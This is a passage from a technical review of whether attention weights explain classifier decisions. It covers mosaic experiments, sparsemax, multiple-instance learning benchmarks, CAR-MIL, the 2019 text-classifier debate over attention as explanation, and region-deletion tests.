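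With an ordinary softmax, the model labelled 95.0% of the test mosaics correctly and its focus was correct in 79.8%, about seven times the chance rate. It had therefore learned much about where to look without being given the relevant locations in training. But in at least 15% of the mosaics, the label was right even though the region with the most attention carried no information about it, and the model's accuracy does not show which mosaics these were.

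In preliminary experiments, the weights had usually been spread over several regions when the label was right and the focus wrong. This suggested forcing them to concentrate. One option is to add a penalty on entropy, $-\sum_i\alpha_i\log\alpha_i$, which is smallest when a single region has all the weight. Another is to replace the softmax with sparsemax, which picks the set of weights closest to the ratings,

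$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{p}}\lVert\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{e}\rVert^2 ,$$

where the entries of $\mathbf{p}$ must be non-negative and sum to one. Unlike softmax, sparsemax can give a region a weight of exactly zero. Ratings of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which softmax turns into 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Halving the ratings gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Spherical softmax divides each squared rating by the sum of the squares, so it gives ratings of 1 and −1 the same weight.

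Pandey and colleagues compared these methods with hard attention, both on the photographs and on a larger set of points in a plane:

| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: correct focus | Points: accuracy | Points: correct focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 77.8% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 77.3% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 77.1% |
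| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 12.1% |

On photographs, sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 percentage points without lowering accuracy. The entropy penalty made the weights more concentrated but didn't move them to the relevant region. On the points, neither sparsemax nor spherical softmax helped.

The advantage of sparsemax also disappeared when the model merged features from the last hidden layer of the focus network instead of raw pixels, which is closer to how practical attention classifiers work. The focus was then correct in 85.5% of the photograph mosaics with sparsemax and 86.2% with softmax, while spherical softmax still led with 91.3%. These are averages over three training runs, without error bars. On this evidence, sparse maps are not reliably more correct than diffuse ones, although they look more decisive.

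The accuracy and focus figures for hard attention on the points can't both be right as described. At test time, the classification network receives only the highest-rated region. The highest-rated background region is independent of the label, so with three equally likely classes, an answer based on it can be right in at most a third of all mosaics. Even if the model also classified every mosaic with correct focus correctly, its accuracy would be at most about 45%, not the reported 97%. One of the two figures must be mistaken or come from a different procedure, so they are poor evidence against hard attention.

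### Why the focus stops improving

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, traced the poor focus to the way soft attention is trained. They fixed the focus network so that the foreground always had the same weight $\alpha$, and studied how the classification network learned. They solved a simplified case exactly. In this case each class has a single foreground vector, and these vectors are at right angles to one another and to the background. The classification network is linear, and during training its class vectors keep their directions and only grow in size. If $\mu$ is that size and there are $C$ classes, the probability of the correct class works out as

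$$\frac{e^{\alpha\mu}}{e^{\alpha\mu}+C-1}.$$

The foreground weight $\alpha$ and the size $\mu$ of the class vectors appear only as a product, so doubling $\mu$ has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. With three classes and half the weight on the foreground, the correct class has a probability of 0.58 when $\mu$ is 2 and 0.99 when $\mu$ is 10. The classification network can therefore compensate for a mediocre map by enlarging its class vectors. A better map then reduces the loss (the negative logarithm of this probability) only slightly. The loss falls with $\alpha$ at a rate of 0.85 when $\mu$ is 2, but only 0.13 when $\mu$ is 10.

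Hard attention doesn't allow this compensation, because the classification network sees one region at a time. If half the weight is on background regions, half of the network's training examples carry no information about their labels, so it can only guess on them. With three classes, the loss can't fall below about 0.55 unless weight moves to the foreground. The drawback is that the classification network learns very slowly early in training, when nearly all the examples are background. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) points out that soft attention is often described as an approximation to choosing one region but is formally a different model.

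In the simplified case, all the training methods eventually reach the ideal focus, but at different speeds. The analysis therefore explains why focus improves slowly once the labels are right, but it doesn't show that soft attention must end up with a bad map.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy proposed starting with soft attention and then switching to hard attention. They also tested maximum-likelihood training, which classifies every region separately and averages the probabilities using the attention weights. They used a stricter measure of success than the earlier mosaic experiments, counting a mosaic only if the attention weight on the foreground and the probability of the correct class both met a threshold of 0.8. On CIFAR-10 mosaics with five regions, soft attention scored 37.1% on this measure, switching from soft to hard attention 59.0%, and maximum likelihood 62.0%, with accuracies between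 75% and 78%.

On mosaics from CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, soft attention did much better. It reached 79.2% with five regions, and the combined method reached 83.2% but lost three points of accuracy. With 20 regions, the three methods were within a percentage point of one another. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also used different networks and five times as many training mosaics for CIFAR-100, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the pictures.

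### Digits that count for and against a class

Only one of the nine regions in a mosaic matters, but many real inputs also contain evidence against a class. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) introduces a dataset for studying such evidence. It extends the bags of handwritten digits on which Ilse and colleagues had tested attention pooling. Bags with neither an 8 nor a 9 form class 0, bags with an 8 but no 9 form class 1, bags with a 9 but no 8 form class 2, and bags with both form class 3. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and refutes classes 0 and 2, while a 9 supports classes 2 and 3 and refutes classes 0 and 1.

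Early and his co-authors distinguish between which digits matter and which class each one supports. In a bag with an 8 and a 9, the attention map correctly highlighted both. It couldn't show that the 8 counts against class 2 and the 9 against class 1, because attention weights are never negative and are the same for every class. They scored each explanation method by how well it ranked the digits for each of the four classes, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Attention weights scored 0.75, while a method that removes many different subsets of digits and fits a linear model to the results scored 0.92 on the same classifier. The classifier therefore contained information about the classes that the attention map didn't show.

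Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, used this dataset under the name Four Bags, with labels for supporting and refuting digits that they took from Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and Eberle (2024), in *xMIL*. They measured how well the attention weights pick out supporting digits, using the area under the precision-recall curve, and did the same for refuting digits with the weights reversed, so that the lowest weight became the highest score. Their combined score is the average of the two, so the score for refuting digits alone follows by arithmetic:

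| Explanation | Supporting digits | Combined | Refuting digits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 30.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| Plain attention pooling | 86.8 | 53.1 | 19.4 |
| Same model, given one digit at a time | 87.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Patch scores from an additive model | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 | 92.6 |

Plain attention pooling classified the bags almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 99.1, where 100 means every bag in a class scores above every bag outside it. Its attention weights identified the supporting digits well but identified the refuting ones worse than random scores did.

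This follows from the dataset's rules. No digit refutes the label of its own bag, because a bag with an 8 belongs to class 1 or 3, and an 8 supports both. A digit can refute only classes that the bag doesn't belong to, and the digits that do this are the same 8s and 9s that determine the label. A perfect attention map would put all its weight on those digits, so reversing it would rank them last.

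Ilse et al. did not claim that low attention signals evidence against a class, and the question hardly arises in their setting, which has one kind of positive instance. Their abstract does say that attention "provides insight into the contribution of each instance to the bag label", and a contribution can be negative. But reversed weights are a poor way to find negative contributions, because a low weight mostly means that a region added little to the weighted sum, whichever class it favoured. The combined score of 53.1 is good evidence that one attention map isn't enough to answer questions about several classes. It is not evidence that the map fails to find the digits that matter. The relevant score for that is 86.8, which CAR-MIL did not beat.

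Finding the right digits is harder when they are scarce or when their relevance depends on the other digits in the bag. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) used bags in which a single 9 was the only positive digit, and found that attention pooling separated the 9s from the other digits much less clearly than its own pooling method did. Chraki and her co-authors also tested a dataset called Adjacent Pairs, where a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. Plain attention scored 76.9 for supporting digits, against 54.2 for random scores. Plain attention can't be perfect on this task because it scores each digit without seeing the rest of the bag. The 0 should score higher than the 4 in a bag with 0, 1 and 4, but lower in a bag with 0, 3 and 4, so no fixed scores for the two digits can be right in both bags.

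### A second attention branch

CAR-MIL tries to obtain the missing evidence by training a second attention branch. The main branch uses ordinary attention pooling. The second, called the counterfactual branch, has the same design but separate parameters, and it assigns its own weights to the same regions. The same classification network scores both weighted sums, so any difference between the two sets of class scores comes from the weights.

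The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{close}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty when the main branch predicts a wrong label. To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$, the method subtracts the counterfactual class scores from the main ones and treats the differences as class scores, with the true class as the right answer. This pushes the counterfactual branch to lower the score of the true class relative to the others. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{close}}$ penalises the distance between the two branches' ratings before the softmax, so that the counterfactual branch changes as little as possible. The constants $a$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

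For a linear classification network, Chraki and colleagues show that the most effective small change lowers the ratings of the regions that most strongly favour the true class, or raises the ratings of those that count most against it. Training thus pushes the main branch to put weight on regions that affect the choice between classes, which training on the label alone doesn't do. On Adjacent Pairs, the score for supporting digits rose from 76.9 to 85.7. The bag-level AUC also rose, from 85.7 to 94.1, so some of the improvement may come from a better classifier.

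Chraki and her co-authors interpret bright areas of the counterfactual map as evidence against the prediction. The digit results don't test this interpretation, because no digit in either dataset refutes its own bag's label. In a bag with an 8 and no 9, training moves the counterfactual weights away from the 8, which is also the digit that refutes classes 0 and 2. If CAR-MIL's refuting score of 92.6 uses reversed weights, as their general formula does, it means that the counterfactual map is dark on the important digits and would identify much the same digits as the main map. The plain model scored 87.5 on refuting digits when given one digit at a time, so most of this information is also available without retraining.

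The method's effect on tissue slides was modest. Chraki and her co-authors trained two versions, one measuring the distance between the branches' ratings by average absolute difference and the other by angle. The angle version made the largest gains over plain attention pooling, on the two hardest tasks. For predicting a mutation in lung cancer, AUC rose from 74.0 to 78.1, with standard deviations of about 4. For sorting breast tissue into seven classes, balanced accuracy rose from 38.2% to 43.1%. On two easier cancer subtyping tasks, the results were within half a point of plain attention pooling.

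On the Camelyon16 slides, plain attention already scored 93.2 for identifying the tumour patches, and CAR-MIL scored 94.8 or 91.7 depending on the distance used. A transformer-based model in the same comparison had a slide-level AUC of 99.9, but its attention map scored only 28.2.

The choice of distance also changed the counterfactual map. On the breast tissue slides with seven classes, the map made with the absolute difference was roughly a negative of the main map, with a correlation of −0.67. With the angle, the correlation averaged 0.20 and varied widely. It is hard to see how both counterfactual maps could show the evidence against the same prediction. In a removal test, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily as patches were deleted, while the plain model's did not. But Chraki and her co-authors ordered CAR-MIL's patches for deletion by the difference between its two maps, and the plain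 model's by attention weight, so the test doesn't show that the main map alone became more faithful.

### From mosaics to photographs

Pandey and his co-authors call their task "cartoon-like". They don't expect real images to have labels that depend on a single region or backgrounds that are independent of one another. In a mosaic, the background is also independent of the label, so a model that focuses on it has made a mistake. In a photograph, a classifier may rely on the lawn around a dog, and a map that faithfully shows this would be counted as incorrect focus.

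Photographs also spread the evidence over many regions. A dog covers several cells of the grid, and any one of them might be enough for the label, so there is no single correct place for the largest weight. Mosaics also favour the attention map because each region reaches the attention layer separately, whereas the encoder of an ordinary image classifier has already mixed information from neighbouring regions. However, a model for photographs often starts from an encoder that already recognises objects, which may make good regions easier to find. The 79.8% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower estimate for photographs.

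Early and colleagues came closer to natural images with SIVAL, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. Each photograph is divided into about 30 segments labelled as object or background, with about 15% belonging to the object on average. Attention weights scored 0.72 for ranking the segments, compared with 0.80 when the same model classified each segment alone. Part of the gap again comes from the scoring, which required rankings for both the true class and the negative class, while attention gives the same ranking for both. The varied surroundings make it harder for a model to rely on the background, but they don't rule it out. The segment labels record only where the object is, as did the boxes that Pandey and colleagues compared with a captioner's maps, so finding out what a model used requires intervening on the model or its input.

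## Experiments that change the attention weights of trained classifiers

The simplest intervention on a trained attention model is to change its attention weights, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. Researchers have done this mostly with text classifiers, and their results started the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions.

The experiments are relevant to images because the pooling step is the same. Ilse and colleagues used this attention pooling on tissue slides, with patches in place of words.

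The comparison is weakest at the encoder, because the recurrent encoders in these text classifiers mix information across the whole text, while convolutional encoders mix mainly neighbouring cells. Most of the text tasks also have only two classes, and a film review may contain dozens of words that reveal its label. Bibal and colleagues repeat an earlier survey's warning that findings about images may not hold for text, because people understand the two so differently. This difference in understanding matters more for how people read an attention map than for what the model computes.

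### Agreement with gradients and with word removal

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent classifiers with attention on twelve English-language tasks. Seven were two-class problems, including predicting the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles, and diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries. Four were question-answering tasks, and the last was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

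For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by two other measures of importance. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, deletes the word and records how much the output changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 if agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 if the rankings are exact opposites. The table gives average values for five of the tasks:

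| Task (class) | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, each word encoded alone | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AG News (world) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes (diagnosed) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on just over two-thirds of word pairs. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder lowers the correlation, because the correlations were much higher when the network encoded each word alone. This is plausible, but when words are encoded separately, part of the correlation is built into the gradient, as in the formula that Lopardo and colleagues derived.

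It is unclear whether attention weights should agree with gradients. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as ground truth, and they admit that how strong a correlation to require is subjective. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) examines how explanation methods are evaluated, and the subtitle of *Order in the Court* (2021) is "Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement". If the reference methods disagree with one another, a low correlation with one of them is not evidence against attention in particular.

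In Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, however, gradients and leave-one-out did agree better with each other than with attention. On average, the τ between them was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients. The sentence-pair task was an exception. Even so, this agreement is weak evidence that either measure is right, since both measure how the output responds to a change in a word. An attention map could accurately show where the weighted sum came from and still disagree with both. The low correlations therefore count against the claim that regions with larger weights have larger effects, but not against the weaker claim that the weights show where the sum came from.

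Long texts are also a problem, because τ counts the order of hundreds of irrelevant words as much as the order of the few that matter. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement may be strong for the top few words. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) dispute much of the rest of Jain and Wallace's paper but find the correlation experiments convincing.

### Shuffled and searched-for weights

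Jain and Wallace next kept each text's word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times. They recorded the median change in the output, which for two classes is the change in the predicted probability. In one negative film review, the attention map highlighted the word "waste", but the median change was only 0.006. In many other texts, one word also held a large share of the weight and shuffling made little difference. The main exception was the diagnosed cases in the diabetes task, where a few words almost determine the diagnosis and moving weight away from them changed the prediction considerably.

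Jain and Wallace also used an optimiser to search for misleading maps. For each text, it made the weights as different as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps that don't overlap. The divergence often came close to this maximum. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

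Measuring changes in probability makes confident classifiers look less sensitive than they are. If the score of a two-class model falls from 8 to 5, a drop of more than a third, the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9933, which is within the tolerance of 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search bypasses the layer that computes the weights. A trained model uses one set of parameters to produce the weights for all texts, but the search finds new weights for each text, so it doesn't show that any model would produce them. The search also has a great deal of freedom, because an average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

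This objection shows that the attention map found by search is not an equally good explanation, because the model never used that map. The objection is weaker against the shuffling result. If a classifier gives nearly the same output after its attention weights are randomly shuffled, that output doesn't depend much on which word received which weight.

### Removing positions until the label changes

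Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten ratings. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others combined words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and for these the paper tested only the final attention layer, over sentences. Both types were built with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that reached two words on either side, or no encoder, which gave 24 combinations of model and dataset across the four datasets.

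Serrano and Smith first removed either the position with the largest weight or another chosen at random. Removing the position with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more, and where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But in the sentence-level recurrent models, neither removal changed the label for between 84.2% and 89.6% of documents, although the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence, so any one of them is enough.

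They then removed positions one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the label changed. A good ranking should change it after few removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random order, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight. The gradient here is taken with respect to the attention weight, and with a linear last layer it works out as

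$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_i}=p_c\Bigl(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_i-\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{v}_i\Bigr),$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The bracket is the position's dot product for the predicted class minus its average over all classes. The gradient therefore ranks positions by how strongly their vectors favour the predicted class over the others, and multiplying by $\alpha_i$ turns this into a contribution. In effect, the experiment compares the attention weight alone, the dot product alone and the two together.

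The attention ranking often beat the random ranking but did worse than the other two. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking was. In ten of these models, it was faster on more than half of all documents.

Attention did better on the first removal. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the position with the largest attention weight changed the label more often than removing only the position with the largest gradient. In all 24, removing the position with the largest product changed the label more often than removing the one with the largest attention weight. So the attention weight carries information about which position matters most, and including the dot product improved on it, as the algebra of the linear case suggests it should.

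The encoder's reach made a large difference. Word-level models with a recurrent encoder often kept their label until a very large share of the words was removed. Those with a convolutional encoder changed their label much sooner, and those with no encoder sooner still. Without an encoder, attention weights ranked positions about as well as gradients or better, though ranking by the product of the two still often changed the label with fewer removals. Word-level models without an encoder were only a few points less accurate than the recurrent ones (72.3% against 75.5% on Yahoo Answers and 58.2% against 62.3% on Yelp).

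If the same pattern holds for images, attention weights should be more informative for patches that the encoder processes separately than for cells of a deep convolutional grid. Serrano and Smith also point out that their test sets a low standard, because it checks only whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, not whether those vectors still represent the original words.

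### Whether the classifier needs attention at all

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models on the two-class tasks with all attention weights fixed at equal values. They measured F1, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every positive case and labels no negative case as positive. On film reviews, F1 fell only from 0.902 with learned weights to 0.879 with equal weights, and on AG News from 0.964 to 0.960. The largest fall was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks from their later experiments.

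A model retrained with equal weights can tell us whether the task requires learned attention, but not whether the original model relied on its weights. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tested the two separately. They imposed equal weights either throughout training and testing or only on the finished model, and they also shuffled the finished model's weights. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where they are BLEU:

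| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN question answering | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

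Vashishth and his co-authors attribute the contrast to what the weights depend on. When the input is a single text, each word's rating depends only on that word's vector, and they argue that the layer works as a gate that scales each vector up or down. With two texts, the rating also depends on the second text, and in translation it depends on the decoder's state. They conclude that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning in two-text tasks and translation, but not for single texts.

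The gate argument seems weak. A gate that passes 60% of one vector and 1% of another still determines what the classifier receives. The trained review models relied on their weights to some extent, since they lost about five to eight points of accuracy when the weights changed.

The fall in accuracy on sentence pairs shows that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the words with the largest weights are the reason for the label. The fall was 41.8 points, from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is chance level for three labels. As Vashishth and his co-authors describe the model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. Equal weights therefore remove all information about the second sentence, so the model can only guess. Bibal and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Mohankumar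 and co-workers in which shuffling the weights made little difference to recurrent models on several tasks, including sentence pairs and question answering.

To check the attention maps, Vashishth and his co-authors asked annotators whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. With the weights shuffled, the annotators found these words relevant in only 12% of the film reviews they examined, yet the model still labelled 84% of those reviews correctly. On a question-answering task, shuffling left only 24% of the answers correct.

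Image and slide classifiers with attention pooling resemble the review classifiers, because they rate each region without a second input. On Ilse and colleagues' breast tissue images, equal weights also did about as well as learned ones. An image captioner is more like a translation model, because its ratings also depend on its current state. In transformers, shuffling the self-attention weights substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, even those with a single text.

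### Random seeds, borrowed weights and a trained alternative

To judge whether an alternative map is extreme, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much maps vary between ordinary training runs. They trained the same model eight times with different random seeds. For short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the weights changed surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal with the seed alone, which makes the very different maps that Jain and Wallace's search had found for these patients less remarkable.

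Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed attention weights from one model to another. The receiving model transformed each word separately, with no information about its neighbours, and combined the results using weights that they supplied. If the weights mark informative words, the simple model should benefit from them. The first three rows of the table compare equal weights, weights that the simple model learned for itself, and weights borrowed from the ordinary recurrent model. All figures are F1:

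| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the borrowed weights than with its own on all four tasks, although the margin was small except on diabetes. This is evidence that the borrowed weights are not arbitrary.

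The last row uses weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to the per-text search. They trained a complete second model, $a$, to copy the outputs of the original model, $b$, while using different attention weights. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a\,\|\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}_b).$$

The first term is the difference between the two outputs, the second measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. A single set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for every text.

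The results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On film reviews, the alternative model reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. When $\lambda$ was zero, so that training rewarded only copying the outputs, the divergence on film reviews was 0.043. Training therefore produced very different weights only when it also rewarded divergence. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their curves suggest that attention is easy to manipulate, but maintain that the per-text search greatly exaggerated how easy.

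They also point out that the alternative weights were usually poor guides for the simple model, and take this as evidence that such weights are not equally good explanations. But the alternative model did use those weights. Its recurrent encoder could copy information about the word "brilliant" to the position of "by", and the model could put the weight there. That weight would be a useless guide for the simple model, which can't move information between positions. The test therefore measures whether the weight on a position can be read as weight on its word. A heatmap depends on this property, and the ordinary models did fairly well. A model can lose the property and keep its accuracy, though, so a viewer couldn't detect the loss from the model's labels.

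Tutek and Šnajder are cautious about this experiment for a different reason. A model trained to copy another's outputs also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards similar patterns in the data and similar weights. If the weights still diverge widely, the model may have found a second good explanation or a bad one, and one can't tell which without knowing which words could justify the label. They also mention work in which models learned to keep attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy, so a model may be harmful even if its attention map looks harmless.

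### Keeping each vector close to its input

Tutek and Šnajder give the best explanation of why recurrent classifiers react so little to changes in their attention weights. With a linear last layer, the score of a text is the weighted average of the scores that its positions would receive alone. They plotted these separate scores as probabilities and found that in an ordinary model, most positions gave nearly the same probability as the whole text, even for neutral words, because the encoder had spread information about the class across the sentence. If four positions have scores of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, any choice of attention weights gives an average between 1.9 and 2.1.

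Their proposed penalty on the distance between each encoded vector and its word's original vector changed this considerably. The table shows the effect of shuffling the weights, with F1 in per cent:

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | Fall after shuffling | F1, with penalty | Fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| IMDB reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |

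The penalty lowered F1 by about a point and made the outputs three to four times as sensitive to shuffling. On AG News, the average probability of the predicted label based on a single position fell from 0.887 to 0.615, so fewer positions could have produced the label alone.

A model's sensitivity to its attention weights doesn't establish that those weights faithfully explain its decisions. With equal weights, F1 on the penalised film-review model fell by 56.2 points to about 31, well below the roughly 50 that random guessing would achieve on balanced classes. Neutral words probably diluted the effect of the few informative ones, and most reviews were classified as negative. This shows that the model needs concentrated attention, but not that it focuses on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder define the relevant words by human judgement, which brings their standard closer to plausibility,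 and they describe the method as by no means foolproof.

Their preliminary results for deeper encoders are discouraging for images, because image encoders usually have many more layers than the models tested. On film reviews, the fall after shuffling an ordinary model's attention weights shrank from 13.4 points with one recurrent layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With the penalty, the falls were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. Image encoders also spread information differently, so these figures can't predict how an image model would behave, but an attention map over a deep encoder's grid clearly needs its own test.

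A recent model for medical time series passes a zeroing test under more favourable conditions. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) forecast the next values of clinical measurements that arrive at irregular times, such as temperature and blood sodium. Each value vector in their attention layers describes a single measurement, so information from different measurements is not mixed before the weights are applied. On a dataset with 37 measurements from intensive care, they masked the three with the most attention, rescaled the remaining weights, and found that the mean squared error rose by 0.0417. Masking the three with the least attention changed it by about −0.00001. The model's normal error on this dataset is about 0.002, so if both figures are on the same scale, masking the three with the most attention raised the error by about 20 times its normal value.

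Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The result shows that the highly weighted measurements matter to the forecast, and it fits Serrano and Smith's finding that attention weights rank inputs better when no encoder mixes them first. But the comparison with the bottom three is an easy test, because removing a vector with almost no weight can hardly change a weighted sum. Comparing the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, as Serrano and Smith did, would be a harder test. The task is also forecasting, so there is no choice between classes for the map to explain.

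### What a changed or unchanged output proves

If shuffling the attention weights doesn't change the output, the model didn't need that particular map to produce it, so it would be wrong to say that the label depended on the weight falling on the bright region. The region's contents may still have mattered, since the same evidence may have reached the classifier through other positions.

A changed output is also ambiguous, because shuffling adds weight to some regions and removes it from others. In the earlier photograph, the dot products with the "dog" vector were −0.5 for the head and 5 for the sky. Swapping the two regions' weights raises the score for "dog" from 0.40 to about 3.8. Nearly all of the increase comes from the sky, which had almost no weight in the original map, so the increase is very little evidence of how important the head was.

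Setting individual weights to zero is a more specific test. If zeroing one weight changes the label, the label depended on that region's vector, given the other vectors and the rescaling of their weights. If the label stays the same, the remaining vectors were enough to support it. The number of removals needed to change a label means little by itself, since a model with redundant evidence will require many under any ranking. But if another ranking requires fewer removals than the attention ranking, the attention map did not put the most influential vectors first.

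Retraining with equal weights tests whether the task requires learned attention. If accuracy doesn't change, some model can do the task without it, though the original model may still depend on its own weights, as the review classifiers did. A large drop means that the weights carry information the classifier otherwise lacks, which may be an entire second input. If a model can be trained to produce the same outputs with very different weights, then correct labels aren't evidence that an attention map explains a model's decisions, although the original map may still describe the original model.

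*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers still have to test by removing components and observing the effect. Changing the attention weights tests only the computation after the encoder, so to find out whether a classifier used the lawn in a photograph, researchers need to change the lawn itself and run the encoder again.

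## Experiments that remove or replace image regions

Deleting a region from the picture itself also removes any information about it that the encoder would have spread to neighbouring cells.

### The removal test step by step

The test starts with a trained classifier, a picture and a heatmap. Researchers rank the regions or pixels from the highest value on the map to the lowest and record the probability of the predicted class for the intact picture. They delete the top region, run the classifier again and record the new probability, then continue down the ranking until nothing is left. The area under the resulting curve summarises the test in one number. With $L$ regions and probabilities $p_0$ to $p_L$, it is

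$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{L}\left(\frac{p_0}{2}+p_1+\dots+p_{L-1}+\frac{p_L}{2}\right).$$

A small area under the deletion curve means that the probability fell early, as expected if the attention map ranked the most important regions first. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. Either area means little alone, because removing enough of a picture lowers the probability whatever the order. Researchers therefore repeat the test with a random order, and often with the order given by a saliency map, for comparison.

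Suppose the classifier in the earlier example of the dog photograph has only two classes, "dog" and "wolf". The head, collar, lawn and sky had weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Their dot products for "dog" minus those for "wolf" were −1, 3, 0 and 0, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.52. Suppose also that deleting a region removes its vector and rescales the other weights, and that the probability is 0.50 when no regions are left. The comparison map ranks the regions by how much they contribute to choosing "dog" over "wolf", in the order collar, lawn, sky, head.

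| Regions deleted | By attention weight | By contribution | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deletion area (low is better) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Insertion area (high is better) | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

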